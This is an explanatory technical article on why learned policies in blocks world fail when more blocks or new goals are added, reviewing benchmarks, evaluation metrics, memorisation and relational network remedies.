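# Why learned policies fail on more objects and new goals: blocks worlds and relational remedies

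## What does it mean for a policy to generalise to more objects or new goals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation and is now usually a neural network. A policy generalises if it also works in situations that were not in its training. Many policies do not generalise. For example, a policy that has learned to rearrange four toy blocks often fails when someone adds a fifth, changes the starting layout or asks for a different structure.

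Much of the research on this failure uses blocks world, a miniature planning problem. Slaney and Thiébaux admit in *Blocks World*, the web page of a project they began in 1994, that it has "little direct practical significance", though it has been the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s. They argue that it is clear enough to allow both theorems and systematic experiments, and so helps explain why planning is hard and when it is still manageable.

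### The rules, and one instance by hand

Gupta and Nau (1992) describe the best-known version of the blocks world in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. It consists of cube-shaped blocks and a table with room for all of them. Each block sits on either the table or one other block, and can have at most one block directly on top of it. A block with nothing on it is clear. The only action is to move one clear block to the table or onto another clear block.

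Two predicates, on and clear, are enough to describe any arrangement of blocks. A predicate names a property or relation, and an atom applies it to particular objects. The atom on(a,b) means that block a sits on block b, and clear(a) means that nothing sits on a. The action move(a,b) puts a onto b. An instance is a specific problem, with a set of blocks, a starting arrangement and a goal, which is a list of atoms that must hold at the end.

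Take three blocks. At the start c sits on a, while a and b stand on the table:

on(c,a), on(a,table), on(b,table), clear(c), clear(b)

The goal is on(a,b) and on(b,c), a tower with a at the top and c at the bottom. Planning researchers call this instance Sussman's anomaly because tackling the two goal atoms one at a time fails in either order. If on(a,b) comes first, c goes to the table and a goes onto b, but then b cannot move onto c because a is on top of it. If on(b,c) comes first, b goes onto c while c is still on a, which leaves a at the bottom of the pile. The plan move(c,table), move(b,c), move(a,b) works, and no plan is shorter because all three blocks have to move.

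### How a policy learns to do this

A state is the situation at one moment, here the arrangement of the blocks, plus the goal if it can vary. After each action, the environment returns a number, the reward. An episode is one attempt, from the starting arrangement until the policy reaches the goal or runs out of steps. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) gave their four-block policies a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.02 for each step before it, so that shorter solutions earned a higher total reward. They cut episodes off after 50 steps.

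Training runs many episodes with a policy that at first acts almost at random. After each batch of episodes, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make moves that led to high total reward more likely and other moves less likely.

The formal frame for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Because this definition covers a single problem, a policy that is optimal in one MDP can be useless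 in another.

### How fast the problem grows

To count the arrangements of N blocks, line the blocks up in a row, for which there are N! orders, and cut the row into k towers. A row has N − 1 gaps and needs k − 1 cuts, so there are C(N−1, k−1) ways to cut it, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. It makes no difference where on the table each tower stands, so this procedure has counted every arrangement k! times. Hence:

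A(N) = Σ (N! / k!) × C(N−1, k−1), summed over k = 1, …, N

For four blocks the terms are 24 (one tower), 36 (two towers), 12 and 1, which add up to 73. For five they are 120, 240, 120, 20 and 1, or 501 in all. Mathematicians know the same numbers from another setting: OEIS's *A000262 Number of "sets of lists"*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, gives 73, 501 and, for ten blocks, 58,941,091. At twenty blocks the formula yields about 3.3 × 10²⁰. (The figure of 2.7 × 10²⁰ in Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2021), in *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks*, is a little too low.)

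An instance pairs a start state with a goal. If the goal fixes the place of every block, there are 73² = 5,329 pairs for four blocks and 251,001 for five, and training can plausibly visit them all. For ten blocks there are more than 10¹⁵ pairs, so a policy that handles them must be doing something other than recalling cases.

### Easy to solve, hard to solve in the fewest moves

Despite these counts, finding a valid plan is easy. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most once down and once up, so a plan for N blocks has at most 2N moves, as Gupta and Nau observe. This is satisficing planning, where any valid plan is acceptable.

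The recipe must be changed before a policy can follow it, because a policy usually chooses actions from the current state alone, with no record of which phase it is in. Halfway through building, some blocks are off the table again, and a rule that puts every such block back on the table would dismantle the new tower. Gupta and Nau's algorithm avoids this by checking whether a block is already in place, which requires every block beneath it to be in place too. In slightly simplified form, if any clear block can go straight to its final position, the algorithm moves it there; otherwise, it moves a clear block that is out of place to the table. This rule needs no memory, and its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest.

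Gupta and Nau proved that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of blocks. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks, not from problems like Sussman's anomaly, which their simple rule solves in three moves. For example, if a is on c and d is on e, and the goal is to have a on e and d on c, each upper block is in the other's way, so one must make an extra stop on the table. With a single deadlock, choosing which block to move there is trivial. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one block to the table may break several at once, and finding the smallest set of extra stops is as hard as a known NP-complete problem about removing cycles from a graph.

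NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Slaney and Thiébaux report that their program for finding optimal plans handles up to about 150 blocks "pretty well". Their *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) provides methods for generating random instances, strong specialised planners for comparison, and a study of how hard and easy instances are distributed.

This makes the domain a fair test for learned policies. A two-line rule solves blocks world at every size, so a policy that breaks down at five blocks can't be excused by the difficulty of the problem. Taking ten moves where eight would do is much more forgivable. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) make the same distinction in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*. They note that blocks world has general policies, which solve every instance whatever the object count or goal, but no optimal general policy that chooses each move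 in polynomial time. The share of instances solved and the length of the plans therefore need separate scores.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A new instance can differ from the training instances in several ways, and a policy may handle one kind of change but not another. The table applies each change to the three-block instance.

| Change | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
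| New starting arrangement | b starts on a, with c on the table | The blocks, the goal, the list of possible moves |
| Renamed blocks | a and b swap names in both start and goal | Everything except the labels |
| More blocks | d joins the others, on the table | The predicates and the rule for moving |
| New goal | The tower must now have c on b and b on a | The blocks, the start, the list of possible moves |

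Renaming must apply to both the start and the goal. Swapping a and b only in the start creates a new starting arrangement, which may have a different solution. When the names are swapped in both, the old plan still works with the same swap applied to it, so any policy that fails after the renaming depends on arbitrary labels.

Adding blocks increases the number of arrangements, the number of possible moves in each, and the length of the plans a policy must complete without a mistake. A tester cannot tell from a bad score on eight blocks alone which of these increases caused it.

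Studies differ in how much they let the goal vary. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) used only three tasks: stacking all the blocks into one tower, unstacking them all, and putting one given block on another. As Janisch and colleagues point out, each task had its own specialised policy. Such a policy needs no information about the goal, because the goal never changes, but it can't be used for any other goal. Janisch and colleagues allowed any arrangement of blocks as the goal, so their policy has to receive the goal as part of its input.

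### Inside and outside the training distribution

Kirk and colleagues formalise these distinctions with the contextual MDP, which adds a context to an ordinary MDP. The context is drawn at random before each episode and stays fixed throughout it. It determines the starting states, the transitions and the reward. In Procgen, a suite of video games for testing generalisation, the context is the number used to generate a level, and in blocks world it is the problem instance. The experimenter chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing. The test is zero-shot if the policy gets no further training on the test set.

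Suppose a program makes training instances by drawing two of the 501 five-block arrangements at random, one as the start and one as the goal. A pair that the program could have drawn but didn't is unseen but still inside the training distribution. An instance with six blocks has probability zero, so it is outside the distribution.

Object count is an ordered quantity, so a policy trained on three and five blocks interpolates when it is given four and extrapolates when it is given six. Kirk and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, combinatorial interpolation, in which familiar values appear in a new combination. For example, if training included single towers of up to four blocks and goals with up to six blocks all on the table, a single tower of six combines a familiar arrangement with a familiar block count. They rank interpolation along an ordered factor as probably the easiest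 test and extrapolation along it as much harder. They see no reason to expect standard methods to handle entirely unseen values correctly without some added assumption about the structure of the problem, but they expect a policy to extrapolate better to new object counts if it was trained on several counts rather than one.

The survey measures failure by the generalisation gap, which is the expected return on the training contexts minus the expected return on the test contexts. This gap can be misleading in blocks world. A random policy can have a gap of nearly zero because it does badly in both sets of contexts, and even a perfect policy can have a positive gap because larger instances need more moves and Jiang and Luo's reward scheme penalises each move. The share of instances solved is easier to interpret.

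The definition lets the context change everything except the set of actions, which Kirk and colleagues assume is fixed. Adding a block breaks that assumption, because the action move(d,c) exists only if there is a block d. Ståhlberg and colleagues conclude that a general policy cannot map states to named actions. Their policy instead evaluates the states that the available moves would lead to, to determine which moves are good.

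### A list of slots or a set of atoms

The same trouble affects the input. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of neural network, takes a fixed number of inputs and produces a fixed number of outputs. To feed it the three-block instance, one can write four digits for each block, a 1 marking what the block sits on, in the order a, b, c, table:

a: 0 0 0 1, b: 0 0 0 1, c: 1 0 0 0

That makes twelve inputs for three blocks. With a fourth block, there are four rows of five digits, so the list grows to twenty and no longer fits the network. The positions also shift: the fourth digit used to mean that a is on the table, and now it means that a is on d. The outputs grow too. Jiang and Luo count 25 possible move atoms for four blocks and the floor, because either argument of a move can be any of the five entities, and a fifth block raises the count to 36. An engineer can reserve spare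 slots for, say, ten blocks, but most of them stay empty throughout training on four, and the network still can't represent an eleventh block.

A relational representation describes the state by its objects and the relations among them, with no fixed number of slots. In the worked instance, this is the set of five atoms listed at the start. Adding block d introduces on(d,table) and clear(d), while the original five atoms keep their form and meaning. Renaming the blocks changes only the names inside the atoms. Gupta and Nau's rule fits this format because it applies to any block x that belongs on any block y, without naming particular blocks such as a or b. Janisch and colleagues argue that for problems whose states and actions vary in size, a fixed-length representation is difficult to find, "if not impossible".

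Someone still has to choose the predicates, and the choice affects which rules the system can express. Jiang and Luo gave their system on(X,Y) and also top(X), their name for clear. A block is clear exactly when no other block is on it, but the system's rule language can't express "no other block", so without top(X) no rule could have picked out the blocks that are free to move.

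## How is the failure tested, and how large is it?

In 2019 Jiang and Luo compared two learners in a zero-shot test. Later experiments use larger networks, more varied training and far more blocks, but few show the failure as clearly.

### Four blocks in training, up to seven in the test

Jiang and Luo used the same three tasks as Džeroski and colleagues: stacking all the blocks (STACK), unstacking them all (UNSTACK) and putting block a on block b (ON). They trained a separate policy for each task, always with four blocks in the same starting arrangement. UNSTACK and ON started with a single column, with a at the bottom, then b, c and d. STACK started with all four blocks on the floor.

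Jiang and Luo tested an MLP and a learner, here called the logic agent, that learns weighted logical rules about the atoms of a state. They trained the MLP five times and kept the run that did best in training. For the logic agent, they used the first run because its results hardly varied between runs. They ran each policy 500 times on every test, with the goal unchanged. Some tests rearranged the four blocks, and others added a fifth, sixth and seventh block to the starting column or to the floor.

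Each move lowers the score by 0.02, so a perfect three-move solution scores 0.94. An episode that times out before reaching the goal scores −0.98. The table gives average returns.

| Task | Blocks | MLP | Logic agent | Random moves | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK | 4 (training) | 0.940 | 0.937 | −0.807 | 0.940 |
| | 5 | −0.980 | 0.915 | −0.948 | 0.920 |
| | 7 | −0.980 | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
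| STACK | 4 (training) | 0.940 | 0.910 | −0.292 | 0.940 |
| | 5 | −0.980 | 0.891 | −0.718 | 0.920 |
| | 7 | −0.980 | 0.828 | −0.973 | 0.880 |
| ON | 4 (training) | 0.920 | 0.915 | −0.837 | 0.920 |
| | 5 | −0.980 | 0.890 | −0.949 | 0.900 |
| | 7 | −0.980 | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

The MLP was perfect in training, but with any added block it scored −0.980 on all three tasks, with a standard deviation of zero, so none of the 500 episodes reached the goal. Random moves did no worse, and on five blocks they did slightly better. An invalid move, such as trying to move the floor, changes nothing but still carries a penalty of 0.02. A network that keeps choosing invalid moves stays in the same state until time runs out, whereas random moves sometimes reach the goal by chance.

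The logic agent stayed close to the optimum throughout. It did worst on STACK with seven blocks, where the spread of its returns suggests that about one episode in a hundred failed and the others wasted a move or two.

The MLP also failed on most of the four-block tests, including some that barely changed the problem. One STACK test swaps c and d on the floor. The logic agent's atoms do not record positions on the floor, so its input is the same as in training. The MLP's input changes because it is a 7 × 7 × 7 array that marks which block is at which position, and its return fell from 0.940 to −0.980. Swapping the top two blocks in UNSTACK or ON amounts to renaming c and d, since neither goal distinguishes between them. The MLP scored −0.940 on the UNSTACK test, which works out to success in about 3% of episodes, and −0.980 on the ON test.

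The remaining four-block tests were new arrangements in earnest. The MLP solved about one episode in ten when UNSTACK began with two columns, and none when STACK did or when ON began with the middle two blocks swapped. (The paper prints an optimum of 0.940 for the two-column STACK test, but two moves are enough, which makes it 0.960.)

### Walking past a cliff, with and without wind

Jiang and Luo repeated the comparison on cliff-walking, a standard task, using a five-by-five grid. The agent must get from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the squares between them are a cliff. Falling off carries a penalty of 1, and the other rewards are the same as in the block tasks. For the tests, they moved the start or enlarged the grid. In a second version, wind pushed the agent downwards 10% of the time, whatever action it chose.

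| Test | MLP, no wind | Logic, no wind | Optimum, no wind | MLP, wind | Logic, wind | Optimum, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.877 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Start top left | −0.980 | 0.749 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.726 | 0.837 |
| Start top right | −0.980 | 0.809 | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.834 | 0.920 |
| Start in centre | −0.917 | 0.859 | 0.920 | 0.859 | 0.672 | 0.868 |
| 6 × 6 grid | −0.934 | 0.841 | 0.860 | −1.110 | 0.345 | 0.748 |
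| 7 × 7 grid | −1.122 | 0.824 | 0.840 | −1.161 | 0.506 | 0.716 |

Without wind, the MLP failed almost every time the starting square changed. With wind, it was nearly optimal from all three new starts and beat the logic agent from each. Both versions used the same network and the same starting square in training. The wind probably helped because it kept knocking the agent off its route, forcing it to learn what to do on many more squares.

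Wind did not help on larger grids. On the windless 7 × 7 grid, the MLP repeated the best route from the training grid, which is one step up, four right and one down. Those six steps end in the cliff there, for a return of −1 − 0.12 = −1.12, and the MLP averaged −1.122 with almost no variation.

This part of the test was hardly fair to the MLP, however, because its only input was its own coordinates. In the fifth column, one row above the bottom, it had to step down on the training grid but avoid stepping down on the 7 × 7 grid, even though its input was the same on both. The logic agent also received an atom giving the largest coordinate, so it could tell where the grid ended.

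### A very small network that saw one start

The MLP in these experiments was tiny even for 2019, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and on the block tasks it was trained from a single starting state. Such a network can earn a perfect return by reproducing three or four moves, and nothing in the reward favours a general rule over a memorised sequence. The result therefore shows that a perfect training score is no evidence of generalisation, but not that deep reinforcement learning can't produce a general policy. Jiang and Luo did not try a bigger network or train the same one from many starts, and the windy-grid results suggest that more varied experience would have prevented at least some of the failures on four blocks.

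Added blocks are a harder case, because training on more four-block starting states would still have left the MLP's spare slots for a fifth, sixth and seventh block empty.

The comparison with the logic agent is more informative than the MLP's score alone. The logic agent trained from the same single start and still generalised, so more data can't explain the difference. But it had help from hand-chosen predicates and from a template for each task's action rules, which Jiang and Luo supplied and say an exhaustive search can find. The experiment didn't test either learner on new goals, because the goal in ON was always to put a on b.

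### The tests that followed

Later experiments varied the training much more. Janisch and colleagues trained on five blocks with random starts and random goals, then ran the best of eight trained policies on 1,000 problems at each size from 2 to 30 blocks. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained on four to seven blocks and tested single-tower goals with 8 to 17 blocks and multiple-tower goals with up to 20. Their two test sets had only 23 and 26 instances. A policy that fails one instance in ten would still have about a 9% chance of solving all 23, so a perfect score on such a small set does not rule out occasional failures.

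In robotics, the policy has to control an arm as well as choose which block goes where. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm on one block, then two, up to a tower of six. They then tested it on taller towers, several towers at once and pyramids, with up to nine blocks. Their MLP baseline, with four layers of 256 units, was much bigger than Jiang and Luo's, but it too failed to stack six blocks.

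Other tests examine large language models, networks trained to predict text. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of blocks world in English, shows the model one solved example and asks for a plan for a new instance. A program translates the answer into formal actions, and a plan validator checks them. If the program can't extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. Any valid plan passes, including one from GPT-4 that took six steps where four would have been enough.

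PlanBench also has versions that replace the familiar words with misleading ones or random strings, a more drastic form of the renaming test. PlanBench hardly tests size, though, because its blocks world instances have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*). Lifting a block and putting it down count as separate steps, so 16 steps are only eight moves.

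The test with the widest range of sizes comes from the International Planning Competition (IPC), a contest between planning programs that began in 1998. The table lists its blocks world instances alongside those from the other tests.

| Test suite | Training | Test | Limit per attempt | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Luo | 4 blocks, one start per task | 4 blocks rearranged; 5–7 blocks | 50 steps | Return |
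| Janisch and colleagues | 5 blocks, random starts and goals | 2–30 blocks | 100 steps | Share solved |
| Ståhlberg and colleagues | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks; up to 20 for multiple towers | 10,000 steps | Coverage |
| Li and colleagues (robot arm) | 1–6 blocks, in order | Up to 9 blocks; towers and pyramids | 50 steps per block | Whole-task success |
| PlanBench | One example in the prompt | At most 5 blocks | One answer | Valid plans |
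| IPC 2023 Learning Track | Up to 29 blocks | 5–488 blocks | 30 minutes | Plan quality |

### How the 2023 Learning Track works

The Learning Track is for programs that learn about a domain from example instances and then apply what they learned to new ones. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that in the 2008, 2011 and 2014 editions, entrants did the learning on their own machines, and the test instances were usually about as hard as the training ones. The organisers changed both in 2023. Entrants submitted an automatic learner without seeing the domains, and the organisers ran it on about 100 easy instances from each of ten domains, with 24 hours and 32 GiB of memory per domain. They then tested the resulting planner on 90 unseen instances per domain, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB per instance.

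In *IPC 2023*, Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023) list 30 easy blocks world test instances with 5 to 30 blocks, 30 medium ones with 35 to 150, and 30 hard ones with 160 to 500. The largest training instance has 29 blocks and the largest test instance has 488. According to *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026), the organisers' example solutions have up to 102 steps in training and 1,786 in the test. The instances may also vary in structure, as *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) points out.

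The easy third of the test is almost entirely inside the training range. A policy that solved everything up to 30 blocks and nothing beyond would therefore reach 33% coverage without extrapolating. Only coverage above 33% measures what the track was designed to test.

Two rules can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to generalisation. According to the competition's website, IPC 2023 (2023), a single invalid plan makes every instance in that domain count as unsolved. All programs also ran on one processor core without a graphics card, because the organisers cancelled the graphics-hardware version of the competition when only one team asked for it. That team was Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, whose entry, Muninn, is a graph neural network, which applies the same weights to every object. Taitler and colleagues acknowledge that the change "heavily disfavors their approach".

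The official score combines coverage with plan length. Each solved instance scores C*/C, where C is the length of the entrant's plan and C* is the length of a good reference plan, and each unsolved instance scores 0. The winning program, GOFAI, scored 46.4 out of 90 in blocks world. That total could come from nearly perfect plans for about half of the instances, or from solving all 90 with plans about twice as long as necessary, which is the worst that Gupta and Nau's two-line rule can do. The score alone therefore can't distinguish generalising to every instance from failing on about half of them.

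### The same policy with a different limit

Coverage avoids that ambiguity, but it depends on how many steps a policy is allowed. Ståhlberg and colleagues allow 10,000, which would be too many for a meaningful test with five blocks. Counting the legal moves between all 501 five-block arrangements shows that random play returns to a given five-block tower once every 2,140 moves on average, so it would nearly always find the tower within the limit. Their tests start at eight blocks, which have 394,353 arrangements, so random play is much less likely to succeed.

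They also ran each trained policy in two ways. The first draws the next state at random according to the network's probabilities, and the second takes the most probable state not yet visited. In blocks world, both ways solved every instance. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, one trained policy solved 14% of the instances the first way and 77% the second way. However, on the 15 instances with a known shortest plan, the second way took 23,839 steps in total when 308 would have been enough. With a limit of a few hundred steps, it would fail on many of the instances it solved.

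A fixed step limit can also exaggerate the decline in a policy's success as blocks are added. Janisch and colleagues allow 100 steps at every size. Gupta and Nau's rule takes at most 2N moves for N blocks, so it would always finish, but the margin for wasted moves shrinks as N grows. With five blocks, the limit is at least ten times the number of moves the rule takes, but with thirty it may be less than double. A policy that wastes the same share of its moves at every size could therefore pass with five blocks and fail with thirty.

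Li and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing 50 steps per block, but they count an episode as a success only if every block is in its goal position at the last time step. In one type of failure they record, a finished six-block tower topples and the arm has too little time to rebuild it. That episode would count as a success if the tower only had to have stood at some point.

### Which version of the network to test

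Training produces a slightly different network after every pass through the data, and researchers usually choose which one to test by trying each on a separate set of validation instances. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* how much this choice matters. They used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to train graph neural networks to imitate an optimal planner on nine domains. The blocks world training instances had 7 to 14 blocks.

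They then chose a version in three ways from the same training run:

- by loss, meaning how closely the network's predictions matched the optimal planner's on 12 instances with 15 to 17 blocks;
- by coverage on a fixed set of instances of those sizes;
- by dynamic coverage, which generates ten instances with 15 blocks, ten with 16 and so on, until the policy solves fewer than 30% of them, and then adds up the coverage at each size.

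To compare the chosen versions, they generated new instances at every size and tested until they knew the coverage to within five percentage points, with 90% confidence. Their measure, Scale, is the largest size a policy reaches before its coverage falls below 30% at two sizes in a row. In blocks world, the version chosen by loss reached 56 blocks, the one chosen by fixed coverage 24, and the one chosen by dynamic coverage 59. A researcher who used only the fixed set would have concluded that the method fails at less than half the size it can handle.

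Of the two older methods, fixed coverage did better in Transport, another delivery domain, where it reached 37 objects and loss reached 23. Dynamic coverage reached 67 there and was best in all nine domains, though it took about eight times as long as validation on the fixed set. Many versions of a network will tie on a set of a dozen instances, so such a set distinguishes poorly between them.

This is relevant to the older results too. Jiang and Luo chose their MLP by its return in training, so their selection could not favour a run that happened to generalise. Gros and colleagues consider it critical to validate on larger instances than those used in training. But Ståhlberg and colleagues validated on seven blocks, the most in their training range, and still solved every blocks world test, so larger validation instances are not always necessary.

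Gros and colleagues also found that the competition's test set doesn't show how a policy's coverage declines as instances get larger. The set has few instances of each size and wide gaps between sizes, so coverage at each size is mostly 0% or 100%. On new instances of every size, the same policy's coverage falls gradually.

The step limit is again a weakness in their own test. In blocks world it is 120 steps plus one per block. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Müller, Oster and colleagues, 2026) reused the procedure with a limit of 100 steps plus one per block, and its best blocks world policy reached a Scale of 55. At that size the limit is 155 steps, whereas the competition's example solutions, at about three and a half steps per block, would take more than 190. Shorter plans exist, but past 100 blocks this second limit is below two steps per block, the minimum when every block is out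 of place.

The same policy did far better on the competition's test set, where Müller and colleagues limited each run to one minute. It solved 71 of the 90 instances (78.9%). Only 60 of the 90 have 150 blocks or fewer, so it must have solved at least 11 with 160 or more, about three times the size at which it failed in the other test.

A time limit also reveals differences between policies that the step limit does not. Müller and colleagues compared this policy, which scores every available action in one pass of the network, with one that evaluates every state the actions could lead to. The two scaled almost equally well, to 55 and 52 blocks. With one minute per instance, however, the slower policy solved only 47.8% of instances. LAMA-first, a conventional planner that learns nothing, solved 56.7% under the same limits, more than the slower policy but less than the faster one.

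## Why does a policy that works on four blocks fail on five?

A policy that works on four blocks can fail on five for six reasons. The network may have no trained weights for the fifth block, or no way to apply what it learned about the other four. Training may have covered only one route to the goal. Some networks accept any number of blocks but behave differently when there are more of them. More blocks also require longer plans, which give the policy more chances to make a mistake. Finally, training on many blocks from the start often fails because random actions never reach the goal. Comparing experiments can separate most of these causes.

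### Weights that training never changed

Jiang and Luo's MLP read the blocks from a 7 × 7 × 7 array, which makes 343 inputs. Each input stands for one block in one position, and is 1 if the block is there and 0 if it isn't. With four blocks, four inputs are 1 and the other 339 are 0. Each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results:

z = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₄₃x₃₄₃

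Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. The gradient for the weight wₖ is δ × xₖ, where δ is the gradient for z. If xₖ is 0, the gradient is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The fifth block, e, was absent throughout training, so its 49 inputs were always 0, and its 49 × 20 = 980 weights kept their initial random values. The sixth and seventh blocks were absent too, so training never changed 2,940 of the layer's 6,860 weights.

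When e appears in the test, one of the inputs for e becomes 1, which adds an arbitrary number to z in every unit. Suppose a unit had z = 0.05 with four blocks and its weight for e in that position is −0.1, so z becomes −0.05. These are ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output 0 for negative ones, so the unit switches off for a reason unrelated to the task.

Starting the unused weights at zero wouldn't help. The network would then choose moves as if e were absent, so in UNSTACK it would select d, which is underneath e. Each enlarged test also requires a move involving e. In UNSTACK and ON, e starts on top of the column and has to move first. In STACK, either e moves or another block moves onto it. If the network has an output for such a move, training could only make it less likely, because moving an absent block is invalid and wastes a step.

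In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) directly tested the effect of an input that never varies. They trained ReLU MLPs of many sizes on linear functions, which are about the easiest functions to extrapolate. The networks extrapolated well when the training points lay in every direction from the origin, but their errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training, as an empty slot is.

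Untrained slots can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jiang and Luo's MLP also failed when they rearranged the original four blocks.

### Learning each block separately

An MLP has separate weights for block a and block b. When it learns that a can move if nothing is on top of it, the weights for b do not change in the same way, so it has to learn the rule again from states in which b has nothing on it. A permutation-invariant network avoids this because it treats blocks the same way whatever their names.

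In STACK and UNSTACK the goal names no particular block, so only the heights of the towers matter. The 73 arrangements of four blocks then reduce to five: a tower of four, a tower of three and a single block, two towers of two, a tower of two and two single blocks, or four single blocks. The 501 arrangements of five blocks reduce to seven, and the 58,941,091 arrangements of ten blocks reduce to 42.

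The failures on swapped blocks fit this explanation, but a maze experiment isolates it better. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to collect good objects and avoid bad ones on a grid, where an object had the same value in every position. They compared MLPs with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position and so don't have to learn about each position separately. All the networks earned the maximum reward of 2.1 on the training mazes. The table shows their rewards on new mazes.

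| Training mazes | MLP | Convolutional network | Larger convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The larger convolutional network could memorise at least as well as the MLP and still generalised better, so its advantage doesn't come from limited capacity. It shares weights across positions rather than blocks, but in both cases a network generalises better when its shared weights match a real symmetry of the task. With ten training mazes, however, no network did well (top row).

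### Memorising a route

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a policy can memorise. They flipped the sign of each object's reward at random and then kept the signs fixed for each maze. No rule could predict which objects were good, but the convolutional networks still earned the full reward of 2.1 on 100 such training mazes. On new mazes, where they had no way to predict the signs, they scored below zero.

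The number of training instances a policy needs depends on the task. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. After training on 100 levels, their better network solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones from the same generator. With 4,000 training levels, it solved 98% of those and 96% of new ones, and by 16,000 the gap had nearly gone. In a maze game, closing the gap took about 128,000 levels. By comparison, Jiang and Luo's policies had one starting arrangement per task. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies similarly trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game came near the maximum score on that level but often did worse than random play on others.

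The two larger studies differ on how much random disturbances help. Zhang and colleagues started the policy from random places and made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. Test scores improved slightly, but the policies could still memorise random mazes. In CoinRun, replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones improved test scores more than standard methods against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to vary between environments. It also varied between Jiang and Luo's cliff-walking tests, where wind helped with new starting positions but not with larger grids.

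More recently, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, explain memorisation through a mechanism they call policy confounding. Early in training, a policy tries many actions and visits many states. As it settles on a route, it sees the same few states repeatedly, and facts that are generally unrelated always occur together on that route. The policy can then rely on the wrong fact when choosing actions.

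In UNSTACK, for example, the training column has d on top, so on the usual route d is always clear while it is off the floor. A policy can therefore score perfectly in training by moving d whenever d is off the floor, without checking whether it is clear. If c and d are swapped, d is underneath c, and the policy keeps trying to move d until time runs out. Jiang and Luo did not check whether their network had learned this rule, but it would produce the near-total failure they saw.

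*Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this kind of failure, where the policy leaves its usual route in an unchanged environment, from failures caused by new rewards, observations or rules of movement. The swapped blocks are an example of the first kind, but adding a fifth block is not, because it changes the state itself.

The same distinction determines what wider exploration can achieve. *Explore-Go* (2024) deals with tasks that differ only in their starting state. Its method begins each training episode with pure exploration for a random number of steps, and the state reached becomes the policy's starting state. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) develops this method further. Moves can turn any arrangement of four blocks into any other, so exploration could in principle cover all 73 starts, but it can't reach a five-block state because no move adds a block.

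*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) calls generalisation from a few contexts impossible without enough structure and prior information. This is because many different rules fit the same few training instances, and the reward doesn't favour one over another. Jiang and Luo's logic agent generalised from a single starting state because its rule language could hardly express the rules that would have failed, whereas the MLP was free to learn them.

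### Networks that accept any number of blocks

Some networks apply the same weights to every object, so they have no empty slots and don't depend on object names, but they can still fail on larger instances. As Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, a policy that reads all the objects gets an unfamiliar input with every object added. Where the failure arises depends on how the network combines information from many objects into one result.

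A network that sums scores over blocks can fail on larger problems because small errors add up. Suppose a network detects whether any block is out of place by giving each block a score and treating a total above 0.5 as unfinished. Blocks out of place score 1, but because training is imperfect, blocks in place score 0.05 instead of 0. With four blocks, the total is 0.2 if all are in place and 1.15 if one is not, so the network classifies both cases correctly. With thirty blocks all in place, the total is 1.5, and the network wrongly classifies the task as unfinished. If it took the maximum score instead of the sum, the result would be 0.05 for any number of blocks in place.

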